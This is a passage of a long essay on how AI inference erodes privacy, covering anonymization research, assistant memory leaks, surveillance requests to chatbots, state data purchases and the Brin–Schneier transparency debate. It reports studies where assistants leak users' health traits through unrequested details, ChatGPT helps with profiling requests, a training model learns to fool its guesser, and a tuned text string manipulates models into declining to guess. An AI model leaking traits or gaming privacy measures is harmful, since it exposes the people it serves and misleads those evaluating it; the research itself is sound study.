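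Rewriting people's words has worked well for hiding their identities. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) started with 53 of Anthropic's interviews from which an AI agent with web search could identify the speaker. After standard software removed names and similar details, agents could still identify 26 to 40 of the speakers, depending on the model. Their own tool blanks out the risky passages, writes several possible replacements and keeps the safest version. After it was used, agents could identify only zero to seven speakers, and the interviews kept 72 to 76 percent of the information a researcher might want, such as how people's jobs related to their views.

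Anyone a model might recognize by their writing, as Claude recognized Kelsey Piper, would also need to hide their style to stay anonymous. According to *I Am No One* (2026), paraphrasing guided by a profile of the author's style makes software 60 to 70 percent less successful at matching texts to their author. Applying differential privacy to the words hid authorship well but ruined the prose. The resulting text had a perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, of about 8,770, compared with 42 for the paraphrases.

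### When a wrong guess counts as privacy

Most of these scores measure how often a guesser is right, so a tool can improve its score by misleading the guesser instead of removing the clue. To demonstrate this, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, built a bad editor. It replaced words that showed a patient's sex with their opposites, such as "he" for "she," where a sensible editor would have blanked them out. On several common measures, it scored as the most private editor in the comparison. But the text still revealed the patient's sex to anyone who knew about the swap. Once the guesser knew, the average probability it assigned to the correct answer rose from 25 to 77 percent.

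Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh encountered a milder form of this while training their model. When they penalized only correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues just well enough to fool the guesser it practiced against, but a stronger guesser could still use them. They fixed this by penalizing any confident guess, right or wrong.

Misleading edits can also hurt the writer. If a tool's edits make an employer's software classify a healthy applicant as ill, she is worse off than if she had left her text alone. Duong and colleagues therefore say that reading a well-edited text should neither improve a guess about the writer nor push it toward a wrong answer.

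The results also depend on which model does the guessing. Duong and colleagues compared pairs of edited texts using three families of models. Changing the model altered 124 of 504 verdicts on which text was more private, but it reversed only five, and the rest changed in how clear the difference was. So a ranking of tools is fairly trustworthy, but a claim that a tool cuts correct guesses to 26 percent applies only to the model tested. The guarantee of differential privacy, by contrast, doesn't depend on how capable the guesser is.

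### What people think they reveal

A rewriting tool helps only people who realize they need it. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 American adults short invented comments and asked which of eight traits an AI model could infer from each. Every comment revealed one trait. Participants spotted it 48 percent of the time, compared with the 40 percent expected from random guessing. Only 8 percent spotted all four traits they were tested on, and 14 percent missed all four. People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely used them.

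The researchers then told participants which trait a comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment. Only 28 percent of the rewrites stopped a model from inferring the trait. ChatGPT, given a simple instruction, succeeded 50 percent of the time. A tool designed to remove explicit personal details succeeded at most 24 percent of the time.

People often changed the wrong words. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace," which wasn't enough to hide the location because few famous palaces have that ghost. A participant did better by turning it into a local ghost story about an executed man and leaving out the ornate halls. In a sample of the rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common method and the least successful. Making a statement vaguer or more general worked roughly twice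 as often as paraphrasing.

The comments weren't the participants' own, and people might take more care with their own secrets. But they might also find the clues in their own writing harder to notice, because they already know what the clues point to. Either way, a defense that relies on each person noticing the danger will miss most of it. Not everyone wants a defense, either. Even after learning what the comments revealed, 28 percent of participants weren't at all concerned about any of the four they saw.

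### What an assistant gives away

People increasingly let software write their messages, but software also has trouble judging what a message reveals. *InferPriv* gave five current models the stored memories of invented users, including records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The models answered routine messages about hotels, flights and meals, and a guessing model then tried to infer the trait from their replies.

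In one example, an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes. It never mentions diabetes, but it asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. A colleague who arranges the travel could easily infer the condition from these requests.

Telling the assistants not to overshare stopped nearly all the explicit disclosures but far fewer of the implicit ones.

| Assistant, told to protect privacy | Named the trait | Let a reader infer it |
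|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 15% | 37% |

The researchers counted a case as a leak if the trait could be guessed within three tries from any of five draft replies, so the risk from one message is lower. They also subtracted the guesses that came up when the assistant's memory contained nothing sensitive. But an assistant may send hundreds of messages a year on someone's behalf, and nobody can take back a message once a colleague has read it.

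Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer didn't help. Neither did deleting the name of the condition from its memory, because the memory still mentioned insulin and a glucose monitor. The leaks mostly happened when the assistant tried to help in ways nobody had asked for. It could get the user a refrigerator by asking whether the room has one, without saying what it is for. *InferPriv* suggests checking with the user before sending anything that might reveal a trait, or showing the assistant only the memories that a task requires. The second idea looks promising because the measured leaks came from memories the task didn't need, but the researchers didn't test it.

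Priya's own assistant might have written her messages turning down lunch. If it tried to be polite by mentioning where her appointments were, it gave Martin's assistant one of its best clues.

### Rules and refusals

AI companies can also try to limit the inferences their customers ask for. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid profiling people without their authorization and inferring their sensitive attributes. Companies enforce rules like these partly by training models to refuse and partly by monitoring customers' use.

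Chatbots do not reliably refuse to help with surveillance. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) asked the public version of ChatGPT in the spring of 2026 for help with tasks such as profiling individuals, monitoring groups and planning camera networks. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests they made in plain language. The study also included 55 less direct requests. Of the 110 requests in total, 16 concerned private traits such as health or immigration status, and ChatGPT helped with 11 of those.

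Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to show the range of what ChatGPT would do, so 33 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often it helps with surveillance. They made each request once, and OpenAI's website didn't show which version of the model was answering. Some of the requests could have come from someone with a legitimate purpose, such as a security manager planning cameras for a building.

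That ambiguity is worse for inference, because a request to work out where a commenter lives looks like a reading exercise. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) observes that such requests don't trigger models' safety training. When Li and colleagues asked three commercial models to identify interview subjects, none refused.

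A company could train its models to refuse more often, but they would lose some useful abilities. The rewriting tools work only because a model can guess what a text reveals. Yan and colleagues have a model explain step by step how it would infer a trait, then edit the words its explanation relies on. This reduced GPT-4o's correct guesses from 71 to about 27 percent. A model that never inferred anything about a writer couldn't warn her what her post reveals. It would also be less useful to doctors, since it couldn't infer from a mention of insulin that a patient might have diabetes.

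Monitoring accounts can reveal misuse that is hard to see in a single request, because a company can consider thousands of requests together. Someone who asks about one stranger's politics may just be curious, but someone who asks about 10,000 strangers is probably screening them. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to China, whose users had used ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring protests on social media. OpenAI could act because the requests went through its own computers.

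### Politics that nobody asked about

Some systems infer sensitive traits without anyone asking for it. Suppose a social network predicts whom its users will follow next, and can store only one number about each user. People who follow one Green politician tend to follow others, and the same is true of people who follow conservative politicians. The most useful number will therefore be low for one group and high for the other, even if nobody labels it "politics" and the engineers don't know what it measures.

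The same thing happens in real recommendation systems, even though they store many numbers per user. In *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied how the social network X suggests accounts to follow. They found a direction inside the system that reproduced users' left-right political positions, and no combination of age, gender and interests could account for it. One would expect this if following is itself political behavior. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) cites earlier research that estimated Americans' ideology using only the politicians they followed. Those estimates agreed closely with voter registrations and campaign donations.

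Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then removed the left-right direction, much as Karvonen and Marks had removed race and gender from language models. Afterward, the system recommended accounts from a wider political range, and its recommendations were no less relevant.

Finding the direction intruded most on privacy, because the researchers first had to infer the politics of a large number of users. They think a platform could hardly do this without breaking the GDPR, and suggest that platforms could instead train a system so that it can't predict the leanings of politicians and parties, whose politics are public. They have not reported a test of this.

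Other systems would stop working without the inference. X's Community Notes asks users to rate fact-checking notes written by other users, and publishes the ones that people with differing viewpoints find helpful. To do this, it has to estimate each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in 13 countries these estimates corresponded to ordinary political scales. Without these estimates, X would lose its way of telling broad agreement from one side voting together. The researchers think X should get its raters' informed consent or give up the system.

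Chatbots draw on hidden inferences too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that models infer gender from the sports a user mentions, and are then more likely to recommend nursing over medicine to someone who does ballet than to someone who wrestles. Engineers can remove a trait like this only if they think to look for it. Even if X removed users' politics from its own system, anyone who could see whom those users follow could still estimate their politics.

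### Outside the reach of the defenses

Refusals and account bans apply only to models that a company runs itself. Anyone can download other models and run them on their own computers, where no company sees the questions. Yan and colleagues tested four small models of this kind, which guessed traits correctly 41 to 57 percent of the time, compared with about 71 percent for GPT-4o. The phone study also used only openly available models from 2024. A holder who must avoid the commercial models therefore loses some accuracy, but far from all of it.

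Downloadable models also help people who want to hide from inference. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh's rewriting tool is a version of one, so it can work without sending anyone's text to a company. A ban on releasing such models would remove a private means of defense as well as attack, and it could not recall the copies people already have.

Yan and colleagues have a defense against particular downloadable models. They add a specially tuned string of text to a post, which makes the model decline to guess. Combined with their editing, this brought correct guesses below 5 percent. But tuning the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which they didn't have for GPT-4o or Gemini, and the string doesn't stop a person from reading the post.

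Old data is even harder to protect, because other people may already have copied what a person posted ten years ago. Text that prevents inference by today's models may not prevent it by those of 2030, and by then it will be too late to edit. This matters most for collections such as Anthropic's interviews, which researchers download and keep. A tool can protect a collection before it is published, but can't do much afterward.

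People also can't rewrite what others say about them. The sister-in-law whose pregnancy came up in the phone study had no text of her own to edit. Even if Priya had cleaned up every message she wrote, a mutual friend could have told Martin that she was seeing a neurologist. Target's customers had no text to edit either, because the clues were in the company's own sales records. The only technical limits on records like those are the ones the company chooses to put on itself.

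### Raising the price again

If technical limits made inference expensive enough, they could restore some of the practical obscurity that used to protect people from casual searchers.

Anthropic's collection contains 1,250 interviews, 53 of which revealed who the speaker was. At $2 an attempt, within the range that Lermen and colleagues paid, trying to identify every speaker would cost $2,500, or about $47 for each person identified. If Anthropic had first removed names and similar details as well as standard software can, and 40 speakers remained identifiable, the cost per person identified would be about $63. If it had used the tool of Li and colleagues and seven speakers remained identifiable, the cost would be about $357 each. In that tool's best result, no speakers would remain identifiable.

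A marketer who earns a few dollars from each name would give up at $357, and perhaps at $47, but a blackmailer might not. Someone who wants to know about one particular interview would still pay only $2 to try, though with a much lower chance of success. So the defense works best against people who search everyone in the hope of finding someone, a kind of search that cheap inference made possible.

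Account monitoring has a similar effect, since someone screening a million people is easier to notice than someone asking about a neighbor. It can push the screener toward downloadable models, which are less accurate and which he has to run himself. The extra mistakes make the results less useful to him, but they also harm the people he screens. An employer who rejects everyone his software flags will turn away more healthy applicants if the software gets worse.

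The protection may work less well if people have to ask for it. If only those with something to hide rewrite their posts, the rewriting may itself arouse suspicion, as an applicant's missing online profile can. The participants in *Beyond PII* also rarely recognized which comments needed rewriting. A forum would avoid both problems if it offered all users a vaguer version of a risky sentence before they post, but the conversation would suffer somewhat because people read forums partly for the details.

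These limits don't make inference much more expensive for insurers, shops or governments. They already have the data or can demand it from others, and they can afford to run their own models.

Martin is an easier case, because he never set out to learn anything about Priya's health. If his assistant had arranged lunch without volunteering guesses about other people's illnesses, he would probably never have wondered. He could still have asked the assistant directly, or copied her messages into a model on his own laptop, but then he would have had to decide to pry.

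## Whose conduct social norms can restrain

If Priya found out that Martin had pried, she could confront him in front of their friends, and he would probably be ashamed. She couldn't shame an insurer or a border agency in the same way. A norm restrains a holder only if somebody can see the breach and punish it enough to outweigh the holder's gain.

| Holder | What it gains by acting on an inference | Who would see it | Likely sanction |
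|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and colleagues | A good story, or an advantage over a rival | Whoever hears the story | Embarrassment, a lost friendship |
| Online crowds | Attention and praise from other members | Everyone, but members may be anonymous | A suspended account |
| Employers and insurers | Less sick leave, fewer claims | Usually nobody | A lawsuit, if the person can prove anything |
| Other companies | Higher prices, better-aimed ads, data to sell | Now and then a regulator or a whistleblower | Fines, bad publicity |
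| States | Arrests, deportations, warning of attacks, control over opponents | Sometimes a court or a journalist | Lost lawsuits, lost elections |

### Friends and crowds

Friends usually gain little by exposing a secret. Martin might get an interesting story out of Priya's illness, but everyone who heard it would know it came from him. The exceptions are people with a strong motive, such as a rival for a promotion, who can send the boss an anonymous tip.

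Social pressure in an online crowd can favor exposing people. Members win praise for finding a new fact about a target, and someone who urges restraint may become a target too. Joining in is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because members expect one another to do it and to disapprove of those who don't.

After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, Reddit users compared the FBI's photos of the suspects with pictures of Sunil Tripathi, a student who had been missing for a month, and many decided he was one of the bombers. Strangers sent his family abusive messages. He had nothing to do with the attack and had probably died before it. Reddit apologized, but most of the people who had spread his name used pseudonyms and had added only a comment or two, so the family had hardly anyone to blame.

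### Employers, insurers and other companies

Employers can hide their reasons for rejecting someone, as Martin did, and competition gives insurers an additional reason not to be tolerant. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers. Ten are ill and cost it $10,000 a year each, and the other 90 cost $1,000 each. If it doesn't infer who is ill, it has to charge everyone $1,900 to break even. A rival that does can offer the healthy customers a price of $1,200. If half of them leave, the first insurer's average cost rises to about $2,600, and it has to raise its price, which drives away more healthy customers. Its managers may want to treat ill people kindly, but they can't keep doing so unless the law requires their competitors to do the same.

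Other companies can profit from inferences without excluding anyone. Samuel Levine ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission until January 2025. In *Testimony of Samuel Levine*, given at a Senate hearing that July, Levine (2025) recounted an earnings call in which Delta's president said the airline could soon be able to raise prices significantly. Delta, which was expanding its use of AI to set fares, told senators that it did not base them on personal data. Travelers can't easily check this, because they see only the fares Delta offers them.

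Asking a company what it knows doesn't work very well either. UC Irvine's *Data brokers* describes an investigation of all 543 data brokers (companies that collect and sell information about people) registered in California. Nearly half failed to respond to privacy requests that consumers have a right to make under state law.

Regulators can impose penalties that customers can't. Bode, Cushing and Masnick report in *Location data* that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the Federal Communications Commission in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations without telling them. AT&T's fine was about $57 million, roughly the company's revenue for four hours.

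### Screening foreigners for their politics

A state can gain more from an inference about a person than anyone else who holds it, and it can do much more to that person. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was starting a program called "Catch and Revoke." It would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas, which the United States lists as a terrorist organization.

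Deciding whether a post about Gaza shows support for Hamas means judging its author's politics, and few students are likely to be real supporters. Suppose 100 of 50,000 students are, and a model correctly classifies 95 percent of supporters and 95 percent of non-supporters. It would flag 95 supporters and 2,495 other students. Officials could correct many of these mistakes by reading the flagged posts, but only if they want to.

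In June 2025 the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media profiles public. It instructed consular officers to look for hostility toward American citizens, culture, government or founding principles, and said that limited access to someone's online presence could suggest an attempt to hide something. In December 2025 Customs and Border Protection proposed that visitors from countries whose citizens don't need a visa should also have to list the social media accounts they had used in the past five years.

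A rejected visa applicant abroad may never learn which online post led to the rejection, and American courts rarely review a consular officer's decision. People already in the country have more protection. When associations of professors sued over the deportation of pro-Palestinian students and scholars, the trial in Boston revealed how officials had chosen whom to investigate. Peter Hatch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) testified in July 2025 that his team had looked into about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website whose operators are anonymous, and had written reports on 100 to 200 people. In September, the judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment.

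An online crowd can identify people for a state to target. Even if a student's friends tolerated her opinions, one hostile stranger was enough to put her on the website.

In October 2025, three labor unions sued over the monitoring of posts. One of them, the United Auto Workers, surveyed its members, and more than 60 percent of those who knew about the monitoring said they had changed what they did on social media. People with strong views about it may have been more likely to answer. Still, Ali and Bénabou's model would predict this result, since people can conform as soon as they believe somebody is watching.

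### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

The government can also learn about citizens without asking them for anything. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But apps collect similar data, and brokers sell it. In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the bureau was buying data that can be used to track people, according to Ban the Cams' *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people* (2026). *Attorney General Bonta Calls on Congress to Stop Government Mass Surveillance*, from the California Attorney General's Office, notes that federal agencies have also bought billions of airline ticketing records.

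AI can now search through a billion records, more than anyone could read. Politico reported that members of Congress saw demonstrations in September 2026 of AI searching commercial data for facts such as who owns a gun or goes to church. Since 1986 federal law has barred the government from building a registry of gun owners out of dealers' records. A model that infers who owns a gun from purchases of holsters and trips to a shooting range could produce much the same list without using those records.

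Both parties have reason to fear this. Brokers have sold the locations of people who visited abortion providers, and the Brennan Center (2026) warns that they could easily sell those of gun store visitors too. A party that uses such data against its opponents can expect the same treatment when it loses power. Perhaps for that reason, Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, have jointly proposed requiring a warrant for these purchases. Montana's legislature voted unanimously in 2025 to close the loophole for state agencies, according to Demand Progress (2026), a campaign group.

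Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, argues that the FBI should use data that anyone can buy. The FBI can arrest people and a shoe company can't, which is a reason to restrict the FBI more, even if it does seem odd to let the company know something that a detective hunting a kidnapper isn't allowed to know. The wider fight over surveillance powers has gone slowly. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* describes how Congress repeatedly extended Section 702, a law on collecting foreigners' communications, for short periods in 2026 while its members argued over warrants.

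### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies that make AI models could refuse to help a government draw conclusions about its citizens. Anthropic tried to do this by letting the Pentagon use Claude under terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to recount the dispute. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk," and on March 6 the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

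The word "lawful" mattered because much surveillance of purchased data is legal, or at least no court has stopped it. In *Government AI is coming for your data*, Scott cites a New York Times story reporting that the government specifically wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing.

On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army has reason to worry about a supplier that could change how its software behaves. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's side, since voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs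 Anthropic.

In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

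People usually keep to norms because they expect trouble for breaking them. Anthropic got into trouble for keeping to one, and its competitors could see the consequences. Public opinion helped Anthropic somewhat but didn't change the outcome. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 53 percent of voters in a March poll said the government should not be able to compel AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations. Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon can use another company's model or download one.

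Companies can also push for more surveillance. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying to let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information on American citizens, while public mistrust of AI labs and their data centers is growing.

### Reciprocal transparency

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, proposed a different answer to unequal power in his 1990s book *The Transparent Society*. He expected governments and rich people to find ways to watch everyone else whatever the law said, so he wanted everyone else to be able to watch them. He calls this reciprocal transparency. If police use cameras to watch the public, the public should be able to watch police stations. If credit bureaus sell people's data, those people should know who buys it, as P2P Foundation's *Transparent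 Society* summarizes the idea.

Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, doesn't think a transparent society would end privacy. In a restaurant, a diner who leans over to listen to the next table gets caught, and other people think worse of him than of anything he might overhear. Brin asks readers to imagine a restaurant that puts paper screens between the tables. The diners would seem to have more privacy, but a snoop could press his ear to the screen without anyone noticing.

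AI has given people many new ways to pry without being seen. Martin can ask his AI assistant about Priya at home without her knowing. Brin's approach would let her see that he had asked. Estonia similarly lets residents look up which government agencies have viewed their data. Such disclosure would be much harder to arrange for a model running on Martin's own laptop.

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks mutual exposure fails when one side is already much stronger. In his example, a police officer demands to see your identification. The officer can then search databases for your name, open a file on you or put you on a watch list. Seeing his identification in return gives you no comparable power over him. Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them.

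He gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate his point. Suppose the value of information is its amount raised to an exponent that represents the holder's power, which is 1 for a citizen and 3 for an officer.

| What each side knows about the other | Worth to the citizen | Worth to the officer | Officer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units each | 2 | 8 | 4 times |
| 4 units each | 4 | 64 | 16 times |
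| Citizen knows 4, officer knows 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| 4 units each, after citizens organize and raise their power to 2 | 16 | 64 | 4 times |

Equal openness makes the inequality worse in this example, so Schneier favors openness for governments and privacy for ordinary people, as in the third row.

Brin's reply is closer to the last row. He writes that citizens have learned to pool their power in campaign groups and to set elites against one another, as when regulators take on tycoons. He adds that secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because powerful people get more out of secrets than weak people do. He also expects elites to control the definition of who is powerful enough to expose, and to exploit every exception.

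Schneier's own examples suggest an answer, since he wants cameras wherever officials wield power over people. The rule can then depend on what someone is doing, without a list of dangerous people. A detective would be open to scrutiny during an interrogation but not at home. Similarly, Martin's company could record how he chooses a shortlist but not his dinners.

Schneier and Brin agree on more than their argument suggests. Schneier describes Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old suspect in a shooting, who secretly used an MP3 player to record a New York detective questioning him. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the recording came out, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15 and charged the detective with perjury. Brin says the case supports his view, but the recording mattered because a court was willing to act on it. If the judge had answered to the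 detective, Crespo would have gone to prison for 15 years even with proof of the lie.

Brin also thinks ordinary people can use exposure against each other. In a passage quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, he recommends exposing the minor sins of intolerant people. This might quiet a gossip who is hiding an affair, but it would not restrain an intolerant colleague who has no sins to expose.

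### Whether cheap investigation favors citizens

The dossier agent that matched human investigators for $16 a person could investigate all 535 members of Congress for $8,560, which a local newspaper could afford. It should also work well on politicians, because they leave behind so many speeches, votes and financial disclosures.

Outsiders have already used large collections of records to monitor those who conduct surveillance. Police in thousands of American agencies search networks of license plate cameras, most of them made by Flock Safety, and the system logs each search. The Electronic Frontier Foundation analyzed 12 million of these searches in 2025 and found that more than 50 agencies had run searches related to protests. By September 2026, more than 150 places had paused or ended their Flock contracts, according to POGO's *Is the Surveillance Reckoning Finally Here?* (2026).

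That is a success for Brin's side. But people can see license plate readers on their poles, while they can't see a purchase of location data. The logs also depend on officers giving an honest reason for each search. Senator Josh Hawley has criticized camera makers for relying on agencies to police themselves (Robles, 2026, *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators*).

Politicians can use the same cheap tools. A staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, built a program that went through 114,647 posts, mostly by House members and journalists, in about six weeks. It tracked Democratic factions and logged which members defended Jeffries against racist attacks. Jeffries' office said he didn't know about it and never used its material. Reporters discovered the program because its code was in a public repository (Mesa 2026, *Democrats' AI Dilemma*), and a more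 careful staffer could have kept it secret.

Governments also hold tax and immigration files that citizens can't query, and they can compel companies to hand over more data. They can also use AI to identify people who inform the public about them. A model that recognizes Kelsey Piper's prose might recognize an official's style in an anonymous complaint, especially since the official's agency has years of their emails for comparison.

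A government can even forbid citizens to publicly identify its officers. In August 2025 Politico reported that Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, and a group of volunteers had identified at least 20 masked ICE officers, partly by using AI to reconstruct their faces. Such a reconstruction is partly invented, so it could lead to the wrong person. That June, Senator Marsha Blackburn had introduced a bill that would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with the intent to obstruct an immigration operation.

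There are good reasons to protect officials from some kinds of exposure. In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband, and wounded a state senator and his wife. The attacker had used people-search websites, according to Biometric Update's *There's a national reckoning in the US on data brokers*. Voters need to know how a legislator votes and who pays her, but not where she lives, and an AI agent that writes dossiers finds both kinds of information.

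So easier investigation probably helps citizens catch individual officials more than it helps them restrain a government. They still need a court, an election or a legislature to punish the misconduct they find. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will gain the power to issue subpoenas on January 3, 2027. With subpoenas, they can obtain purchase records that no dossier agent could find. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists surveillance and ICE among the subjects that lawmakers say they will investigate.

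### What each side concedes

Advocates of tolerance don't expect it to restrain a state by itself. Vaniver also wants to punish corrupt watchers and change bad laws. One reader of *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* agreed that there are too many unjust laws, and so didn't trust most governments with the technology.

Advocates of limits mostly want to restrict institutions. An analyst from the Electronic Frontier Foundation told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*). Demand Progress wants agencies to get a court order before buying sensitive data. Neither proposal would stop Martin from telling a friend about Priya. To enforce a law against gossip, the police would have to listen to private conversations, which is the kind of surveillance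 these groups want to prevent.
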